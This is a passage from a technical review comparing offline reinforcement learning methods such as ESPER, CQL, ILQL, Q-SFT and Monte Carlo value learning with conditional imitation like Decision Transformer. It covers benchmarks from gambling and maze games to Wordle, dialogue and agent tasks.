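Random outcomes are a separate problem that more data doesn't solve. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a gambling game, using data from random play. One of the game's three actions always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. A third of the examples that earned exactly 1 therefore contain the losing bet. A model trained on this data and asked for 1 makes that bet a third of the time and averages −0.17.

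They prove that a model trained by conditional imitation on unlimited data can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't help to predict what the environment will do. The theatre's "booked" label fails this condition because the customer answered the question in every booked chat that opened with "How many do you need?", whereas 20% of all customers who are asked it leave.

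Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, sorts the examples into groups and relabels each one with the average return of its group. One network assigns the groups, and another is trained to predict the environment's next move from the history and the group. Training pushes the groups to reflect differences in the agent's behaviour and to exclude information that would help this prediction. In the gamble, the safe replies would get a label of 6 and all the gambles a label of 1, so a request for the highest label would produce the safe reply. In the film-review case, the writer controls the ending, so the rare good reviews could form their own group and keep their label of 10.

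The researchers compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and CQL on the gambling game, Connect Four and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The Connect Four opponent had a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. In 2048, the agent won by making a tile worth 128. The best possible score in each game was 1.

| Best average score | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
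|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, it averaged no more than 0.2. As the theory predicts, Decision Transformer did not improve in the game 2048 when the data increased from 5% to 100% of five million steps.

ESPER loses some of the simplicity that makes conditional imitation attractive, because it needs a good model of the environment (for the theatre, a model of its customers) and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings. It also doesn't combine parts of different examples, so in the small maze the best label at A would still be 0.5.

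### What the maze benchmarks measure

Results on standard benchmarks depend heavily on the data. In Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine's comparison of published D4RL scores, conditional imitation, filtered imitation and one-step methods do about as well as full reinforcement learning on walking and running tasks. The researchers attribute this to complete examples of good behaviour in the data, which was collected from agents as they learned. The same methods do far worse than full reinforcement learning on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze.

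Conditional imitation that takes a goal as its label, such as a position in the maze, is the one exception on AntMaze. *RvS* (2021) distinguishes it from the kind that takes a return, and only the goal version does well there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen goal helps the model connect parts of different routes, because a long journey divides naturally into shorter ones.

Ghugare and colleagues examined the D4RL maze data and found that most of the start and goal pairs in the tests already occur together in some stored route, so a model can succeed on these tests without joining routes. This also weakens AntMaze as evidence that backups do better by joining routes, since they may do better there mainly by making better use of a few complete successes.

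Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that value-based methods did clearly better than conditional imitation on AntMaze, but worse when examples were scarce. With 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods they tested. With 5,000 expert examples, the value-based methods' performance recovered.

#### Good demonstrations and noisy ones

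Offline reinforcement learning can have advantages over imitation that don't involve joining. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two for tasks whose total reward is at most 1, such as those that simply succeed or fail. They measure how poorly the data cover the best policy with a number $C$, which is 1 for perfect demonstrations and grows as the data leave out more of what that policy does. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

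$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C|S|H}{N}$$

where $N$ is the amount of data and $|S|$ is the number of states. The first term for imitation contains no $N$, so more data doesn't reduce it. With $C=1.1$ and $H=10$, it allows a loss of 0.5, half of the maximum reward. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as the data grow.

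Kumar and colleagues show that no method can improve on imitation in the worst case when the demonstrations are perfect. But they expect reinforcement learning to help when only a few decisions matter. For example, a robot can cross an open room in many ways but must steer carefully through a narrow doorway. The robot can quickly learn from rewards that most moves in the open room are acceptable, whereas imitation trains it to copy every move equally closely.

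Noisy demonstrations can be better still, because the failures show what to avoid. If the noise covers the situations that the best policy would meet, the upper bound on loss for offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the task's length, whereas the bound for imitation grows in direct proportion to the length, even with expert data. Making a task 100 times longer would therefore raise the first bound 10-fold and the second 100-fold.

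Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, using CQL for offline reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for equal amounts of data:

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL's results on expert data depended on careful tuning, which the researchers did without running the policies. Before tuning, CQL did worse than imitation on two of the three tasks and only slightly better on the third. On AntMaze with expert data, tuned CQL reached the goal in the medium maze 55.9% of the time, compared with 53.2% for imitation. In the large maze, CQL never reached the goal, while imitation did 4.8% of the time. With more varied starting points, CQL's success rate rose to 67.0% in the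 medium maze and 5.1% in the large one, higher than imitation's in both.

They also prove that several rounds of improvement can beat a single round when the behaviour policy rarely takes its best actions, by a margin that grows with the length of the task. On seven Atari games with noisy data, CQL did much better than a one-step method, even though the researchers tuned the one-step method using the games themselves. In Brandfonbrener's 2021 experiments with walking robots, a single round had worked better. The results may differ because much of the robot data came from a reasonably competent agent, which left less for later rounds to correct, while the Atari games are very long and offer many chances to recombine partial successes.

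### Teaching imitation to join examples

Supervised training can learn to join examples if the developer puts the joins into its labels. Ghugare and colleagues do this for goal-directed tasks. In the small maze, ordinary training labels the move from A to E with a place that the same route reached later, such as B. Their program looks for another route that passes close to the original goal, then takes a new goal from further along it:

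1. It takes the move from A to E, with E as the goal.
2. It finds C–E–D, which also passes through E.
3. It relabels the move from A to E with the goal D.

The model then learns that the route from A to D starts by going to E, and the stored route from C contains the rest. The program finds nearby states by sorting all the states into groups before training. The method adds about five lines of code and uses no value function.

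The standard mazes hardly tested whether a method can join parts of different examples, so Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in which each policy travelled only within its own region. They then tested the methods on journeys between regions. Decision Transformer and the *RvS* goal method both struggled, and relabelling improved each of them on five of six mazes. Across ten tasks, including some where the agent saw only images, relabelling raised success by a factor of up to 2.5. Without relabelling, giving Decision Transformer ten times more data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

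Relabelling requires a way to measure how close two states are. Coordinates provide one in a maze, and the researchers found that simple differences between pixels often worked for images. For conversations, the developer would need to decide when two customers are in similar positions. Full reinforcement learning leaves this judgement to its value network, but in relabelling a mistake goes directly into the training labels.

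#### Changing the request along the way

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps returns as labels but changes which return the agent requests. At every step, the agent requests the highest return that any stored example obtained from the current state onward. Suppose two examples pass through the same states. One earns 5 and then 1, and the other earns 2 and then 3. Decision Transformer would request 6, earn 5, request the remaining 1 and finish with 6. Liu and colleagues' method also earns 5 first, but it then requests 3, the highest return from that state, and finishes with 8.

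The program learns these best returns by supervised training, without Bellman backups. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that follows the usual rule of subtracting rewards from a fixed request. The method also beat Decision Transformer and RvS on simulated robot tasks. A version with added Bellman-style updates performed about as well as QT, one of the strongest existing methods.

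This method still fails in the small maze. The highest return that any route obtained from A is 0.5, so the agent goes to F and never reaches the point where it could request a return of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the definition to look several steps ahead, and prove that with enough steps the method finds the best policy the data support. Looking one move ahead from A would reveal E, where the best stored return is 1, but this lookahead makes the calculation close to a backup.

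The method offers less benefit for text. If the only score comes at the end and the state is the whole text, the best stored return from the start belongs to one example. As the model copies tokens from that example, the best return stays the same, so the requested return never changes. The method could help in conversation, where a customer's reply may change which outcomes are possible, but lucky outcomes could mislead it there. In the gamble, the highest stored return is 10, so the agent would still gamble.

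Other approaches add a step before imitation. Liu and colleagues describe QDT, which replaces the returns in the data with values from Q-learning and then trains a Decision Transformer on them. In the small maze, the move from A to E would be labelled 1 instead of 0. This solves the joining problem but requires the backups that conditional imitation was supposed to avoid. A developer could also train a model of the environment, use it to generate new examples and label those. A model that had learned that E leads to both B and D could generate A–E–D. For the theatre, however, this would mean relying on simulated customers.

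### Whether joining needs backups

Separate experiments suggest that a value network can join examples without backups if it generalises well. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that examples rarely cross except in simple mazes. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room rarely does. Long conversations are more like the fly's path, so the important question for language is whether a method can join examples that come close without meeting.

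The experiments for both situations used an agent that picks up boxes on a grid and carries them to target squares. In the version with exact joins, the agent moved all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent one during training. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two familiar journeys. In the other version, every training example began with some boxes already on their targets, but the test began with none there.

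The researchers compared value networks trained through backups with networks trained on the outcomes that followed. For exact joins with one box, DQN, a standard method that uses backups, succeeded almost every time, while the two outcome-trained methods did much worse in the test than in training. But DQN's success fell as the number of boxes grew, and it failed every test with four. It often carried a box straight towards the diagonal quarter while others remained behind, which produced an arrangement it had never seen.

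The outcome-trained methods did much better when no exact join was available. After training that required moving two boxes out of three, most methods could also move all three, whether or not they used backups. The exception was a version of DQN without backups, and the researchers attribute most of that failure to poor exploration. DQN with backups performed almost as well in testing as in training. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance both with and without backups, and network size made more difference than whether a method used backups.

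Ghugare and colleagues found no benefit from extra layers, but they were enlarging a policy that imitates stored actions. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged networks that estimate how easily the agent can reach a goal, and they trained them online on 500 million steps. Because their agents kept collecting new experience as their policies improved, even the methods without backups went through many rounds of improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single round on a fixed dataset would be enough. In the film-review case, a network of any size that estimated the average accurately would still favour "The movie was".

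## What comparisons on language tasks have found

On language tasks, a method that predicts returns and acts on its predictions usually beats plain imitation of the same data. The case for learning those predictions through Bellman backups, as full reinforcement learning does, is less clear. Backups have helped most in text games with simple rules. In several dialogue tasks, a predictor trained directly on final outcomes did better than backups. Most of this evidence comes from models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

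### Wordle

A Wordle player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game colours every letter to show whether it is in the right place, elsewhere in the word or absent. Snell and colleagues took off one point for each wrong guess, so scores run from 0 to −6. Their models used the GPT-2 small architecture (about 124 million parameters) but started from random weights, so they had no earlier training on English.

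The first dataset was artificial. Snell and colleagues mixed games from three programs:

- A strong player, which always chose the most informative guess, supplied 9% of the games.
- A middling player supplied 45.5%. Half of the time it guessed a random word, and otherwise it chose at random among the words that fitted the clues.
- A misleading player supplied the other 45.5%. It copied the strong player's first two guesses and then kept repeating them.

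In this data, the player wasted the remaining guesses in five out of six games that had a strong opening, which reproduces the film-review pattern. As expected, ILQL gave higher values to the best actions more often than the one-step method did. This result is about the learned values and does not show that ILQL won more games.

Snell and colleagues then used 214,930 games that real people had posted on Twitter. The posts showed the results as rows of coloured squares, without the words, so the researchers filled in words from a list of 200 that would have produced the same colours. The guessed words are therefore invented, but the number of guesses in each game is real.

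| Method | Average score | Share of the gap to the strong player closed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −2.61 | 0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −2.38 | 27% |
| One-step | −2.23 | 44% |
| ILQL | −2.13 | 56% |
| Strong player | −1.75 | 100% |

ILQL averaged 0.1 fewer guesses per game than the one-step method. Each average has an uncertainty of about 0.03, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain the difference. Snell and colleagues reported the best of twelve settings for ILQL but the best of at most four for the one-step method. If all the settings were equally good, having more to choose from would raise ILQL's best score by only about 0.02. The extra rounds of improvement seem to help here, but a single round achieves about four-fifths of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning.

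### Changing the reward in Visual Dialogue

In the image-guessing task, Visual Dialogue, Snell and colleagues kept the same human conversations and varied the reward. They used pretrained GPT-2 small models, which asked questions over several turns. The original reward takes off one point for each turn. The middle reward, which is the one from the sensitivity comparison, also takes off two points for each "yes" or "no" answer. The harshest extends the two-point penalty to other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell".

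| Method | Original reward | Middle reward | Harshest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The four methods scored almost the same on the original reward, and filtered fine-tuning had the best average. The people in the data already asked good questions for identifying an image, which left little to improve. But they also asked many yes-or-no questions, so as the penalties for those grew, the data became a worse example to follow and the gap between the methods widened. On the reward with the harshest penalties, ILQL beat the one-step method by about one point and plain fine-tuning by 8.6.

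The penalties changed the models' questions considerably. Plain fine-tuning ignores rewards, so the same model produced all three of its scores, and the drop from −5.25 to −10.85 means it received almost three yes-or-no answers per conversation. The ILQL model trained on the middle reward received about one such answer in every twelve conversations. It still identified images almost as quickly as the model trained on the original reward, scoring −5.41 on that reward compared with −5.21.

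The one-step method also achieved most of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning, 94% on the middle reward and 88% on the harshest. This suggests that additional rounds matter more when the data are further from what the developer wants, although three rewards on one dataset are a small sample.

Decision Transformer scored −6.70 on the middle reward, better than filtered fine-tuning but worse than both value methods. It may have trailed the value methods because the score depends on another speaker's answers, so a high return label partly reflects luck.

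The size of ILQL's advantage also depended on how the text was generated. Snell and colleagues tested versions that sampled several complete questions and picked the one with the highest value. On the middle reward, ILQL scored −5.89 and the one-step method scored −7.35. This 1.46-point gap is more than four times the gap between the versions that chose one token at a time, so comparing two particular programs doesn't show how much extra rounds help in general.

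### Games and conversations in LMRL Gym

In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White, Snell, Levine and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks. They built eight multi-turn tasks, each with stored data for training and a simulator for testing. Two of the tasks, a maze and a text adventure about moving through a house, also have a version in which the text doesn't include the agent's location.

The models belonged to the GPT-2 family and had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Much of the data was deliberately mediocre. For the games, the researchers generated near-optimal play and mixed in worse play, and only 11% of the stored maze attempts reached the goal. For the two guessing games, GPT-3.5 generated 1,000 conversations, and GPT-2 models trained on these generated 100,000 more by exchanging messages with each other. The guesser succeeded in 31% of the Twenty Questions games and 53% of the city-guessing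 games. In the third dialogue task, a car dealer negotiates with a buyer, and 53% of the 19,000 stored conversations succeeded.

The comparison included ILQL and a dataset-value method called Monte Carlo, which learns from the observed returns and uses no backups. In the table below, 0 is the lowest possible score, 50 is the average in the data and 100 is the highest possible score.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL |
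|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 |
| House, position given | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 |
| House, position hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
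| Guess the city | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Car dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

ILQL beat plain fine-tuning on every task in this benchmark, though by only 0.1 in chess, and it lost to filtered fine-tuning only on the car dealer task. These scores give little support to the claim that offline reinforcement learning doesn't reliably beat supervised fine-tuning, for which Hong and colleagues later cited the benchmark as evidence.

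The comparison with Monte Carlo is the more serious problem for full reinforcement learning. ILQL did much better than Monte Carlo in the mazes and the house, but worse in chess endgames and all three conversations. Across the conversations, Monte Carlo averaged 77.4, ILQL 68.1 and filtered fine-tuning 60.0. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that backups may be harder to scale to complex language.

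The mazes also suit backups unusually well. Stored attempts that began near the goal were far more likely to succeed, so a good route from a distant start has to end with steps from another attempt. When the text states the agent's position, a network can easily recognise where two routes cross. That can't fully explain ILQL's advantage over Monte Carlo, because ILQL led by 24 points even when the maze hid the position.

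In the conversation tasks, a language model also played the other speaker during testing. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that such a partner may behave very differently from a person, and they intend the tasks as tests of algorithms. GPT-4 scored 0 on both chess tasks, but with only a few examples in its prompt it beat every trained model in the two guessing games, scoring 95.7 and 92.3. It may have had an advantage in those games because the simulators learned from text by GPT-3.5, a related model.

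### Tasks with a single reply

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, used conversations between customers and human agents but trained their models to improve one reply at a time. The three datasets covered retail support (ABCD), services such as travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWoz), and cinema tickets (TaskMaster-3). Most results come from a model with 82 million parameters, and some from one with 355 million.

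The researchers first fine-tuned a model on the human agents' replies. It then wrote new replies, and each earned 1 if an automatic measure judged it close enough in meaning to what the human had written, and 0 otherwise. These scored replies became the offline dataset. After training on 80% of it, the small model's replies passed this test at the following rates:

| Method | ABCD | MultiWoz | TaskMaster-3 |
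|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.7% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| Decision Transformer | 32.1% | 17.1% | 46.0% |

With only 20% of the data, Decision Transformer beat filtered fine-tuning on all three datasets, although both fell slightly below plain fine-tuning on TaskMaster-3. This fits the Atari results, where labels helped most when good examples were scarce. People also rated 100 replies from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human agent's, and Decision Transformer scored highest (2.36), followed by filtered fine-tuning (2.27) and plain fine-tuning (1.98).

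Sodhi and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning improves on plain fine-tuning, but they count filtered fine-tuning and Decision Transformer as offline reinforcement learning, so their conclusion isn't evidence that Bellman backups help. They found ILQL more useful for ranking replies than for writing them. When each method ranked replies from the original model, ILQL's choice passed 28.5% of the time on ABCD, compared with 26.6% for filtered fine-tuning and 25.7% for Decision Transformer. On TaskMaster-3, ILQL scored 43.9% and Decision Transformer 44.2%.

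The researchers had expected ILQL and Decision Transformer to perform similarly. Once two replies diverge, they never reach the same text again, so a method can't combine the start of one with the end of the other. The Reddit tests also involved single replies, and the one-step method tied with ILQL on toxicity.

These results therefore provide little evidence about conversations in which an early question earns a reward several turns later. Sodhi and colleagues suggest studying rewards that span more than one turn in future work.

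### Q-SFT on household tasks and games

Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT on ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, where each task takes up to 30 steps. They trained LLaVA-1.6, which reads images as well as text, on 10,000 stored attempts by GPT-3.5, 34% of which had succeeded.

| Success rate by task type | Plain fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 38% | 28% | 39% |
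| Examine an object | 15% | 7% | 21% |
| Clean an object | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Heat an object | 11% | 5% | 14% |
| Cool an object | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Move two objects | 18% | 15% | 21% |

ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on four of the six task types, tied on cleaning and did slightly better on cooling. Q-SFT did better than plain fine-tuning on all six. Each figure comes from about 100 attempts, so leads of one to three points could be due to chance. Q-SFT's convincing gains are on cleaning and cooling, where plain fine-tuning never succeeded.

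Even Q-SFT averaged only 22% over the six types, well below GPT-3.5's success rate in the data, though the trained model may have faced a harder version of the task because it also had to use images. The experiment shows that Q-SFT lost less of the behaviour it learned from than the other two methods did, but it doesn't show an agent improving on that behaviour.

For the remaining language tasks, Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, starting from random weights for chess and Wordle.

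| Average score | Stored data | Plain fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −4.12 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

In Hong and colleagues' tests, both value methods saved about 1.7 guesses per Wordle game, compared with the 0.48 that ILQL saved on the games from Twitter. Their data came from a weak program, which again suggests that value methods help more when the behaviour in the data is poor. But they tested neither filtered fine-tuning nor a one-step method, so we can't attribute the gain to backups alone. In LMRL Gym's version of Wordle, whose data had the same average score, Monte Carlo achieved 84% of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning.

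Another test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches for a product that matches a request. GPT-3.5 again supplied the stored attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain fine-tuning scored 0.55, an offline version of a value method called ArCHer scored 0.57 and Q-SFT scored 0.63. GPT-3.5 itself scored 0.60 when prompted to reason before acting, slightly below the smaller Q-SFT model that had learned from its attempts.

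### Monte Carlo and ILQL on larger models

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* compared Monte Carlo and ILQL on three multi-turn tasks. The researchers used GPT-2 for Twenty Questions and the car dealer task, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen 3.5-9B for WebShop. They tested the models on object categories, car brands and product types that were absent from the main training data.

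The study's main proposal is a way to add artificial conversations. Each one starts with the first two steps of a stored conversation, and the model to be trained writes the rest, playing both sides. Many of these artificial conversations are poor, so a second network learns a weight for every conversation, real or artificial. It adjusts the weights to make the trained model do well on a small set of real conversations from the test categories.

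The table shows results with and without this treatment. "Less data" means about a tenth of the examples. The WebShop score measures how well the purchase matches the request, and the other scores count the turns left when the agent succeeds.

| Task | Monte Carlo, stored data | ILQL, stored data | Monte Carlo, weighted mixture | ILQL, weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen, less data | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
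| WebShop, Llama, less data | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| WebShop, Llama, more data | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Car dealer, less data | 26.7 | 27.2 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| Car dealer, more data | 32.3 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 37.4 |
| Twenty Questions, less data | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Twenty Questions, more data | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

ILQL led in five of the seven comparisons with the stored data alone, while Monte Carlo led in six with the weighted mixture. Several of these differences are small, and each score comes from only 64 test conversations, so these counts don't show which method is better. The weighting often mattered more than the choice of method. With Llama and less data, for example, it raised Monte Carlo's score from 0.24 to 0.40, a larger difference than ILQL's original lead of 0.06.

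ILQL also seemed more vulnerable to bad examples. When the researchers added the artificial conversations without weights, ILQL's score fell in five of seven cases and Monte Carlo's in three. Backups may be the reason, since they can carry a mistaken value from one conversation into others. The main comparison has no imitation method, so it doesn't show whether either value method improves on imitation enough to justify the added effort.

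We can't tell from this study how backups behave at scale, because the researchers used the larger models on only one task. Hong and colleagues found that Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with model size, but the largest model they tested for this was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Outside language, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that network size mattered more than backups. A ranking of methods on GPT-2 could therefore change on a model hundreds of times larger, and the published tests give little indication of which methods would move up.

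### Weighted imitation of the model's own attempts

Other work from 2026 questions whether multi-turn tasks need value functions at all. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained models to correct their answers after a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again". The starting model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt can include many answers. The program collects all of these attempts before training begins, then fine-tunes on them with weights that depend on the return $R$:

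$$w_k=\frac{\exp(R_k/\beta)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(R_j/\beta)}$$

A correct answer receives less reward the later it comes, and repeated wrong answers are penalized. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds on the first answer, one succeeds on the third and two fail. If each extra turn halves the reward and we ignore the penalty, the returns are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the weights are 2.68, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.36. Filtering would instead discard the two failures.

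Mu and colleagues train on only the last answer in each attempt, along with the conversation that led to it, because the earlier answers in a successful attempt were all wrong and weighting them heavily would teach the model to repeat them. They report that the method matched or exceeded online multi-turn reinforcement learning on mathematics and general reasoning, using close to the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

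The weights come from the exact solution to maximizing reward with a drift penalty. That solution applies to whole conversations here only because the user's message is always the same. The model being trained also generated the stored attempts, so they matched its behaviour more closely than human chats would.

### What multi-turn training changes

Recent results with larger agents mostly concern online training, but they suggest which abilities an offline comparison should test. *PivotRL* (2026) reports scores for Nemotron-3-Super, a large Nvidia model, before and after a reinforcement learning stage that followed supervised fine-tuning. The model's success rate rose from 12.9% to 61.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 48% to 64% on a benchmark of multi-turn customer service. The reinforcement learning stage mixed several kinds of training task and wasn't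 compared with further supervised training, so the gains can't be attributed to one cause.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined such gains more closely in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on coding, software tools, database queries and the grid game FrozenLake, then varied how many turns the agents could take. The table gives the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, averaged across the four tasks.

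| Model and training | A quarter of the turns | Half of the turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 22.6% | 34.3% | 42.5% |
| 4B, GRPO | 20.9% | 38.2% | 51.9% |
| 8B, original | 27.9% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| 8B, GRPO | 23.6% | 45.3% | 59.7% |

Training with GRPO helped when the agents had many turns and hurt when they had few. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues gave the original and trained 4B models the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

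The trained model had mainly become better at recovering from mistakes and keeping a long task on course. In a separate analysis of command-line tasks, the original model was almost as likely to produce the trained model's individual actions as its own, but very unlikely to produce a whole successful sequence of them. This resembles the ability to combine good steps that Snell and colleagues wanted from full reinforcement learning, though here the model acquired it by practising online.

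Zhu and colleagues made the model less dependent on extra turns by varying the turn limit during training and telling the model how many turns remained. The 4B model's average with a quarter of the turns rose to 28.3%, and its average with all turns rose slightly to 53.3%.

A test that scores single replies, like the one by Sodhi and colleagues, would miss most of what changed in these agents. The results also suggest that offline training data should include conversations that went wrong and then recovered. A theatre that kept only its smoothest chats would have few examples of a clerk correcting a mistake.
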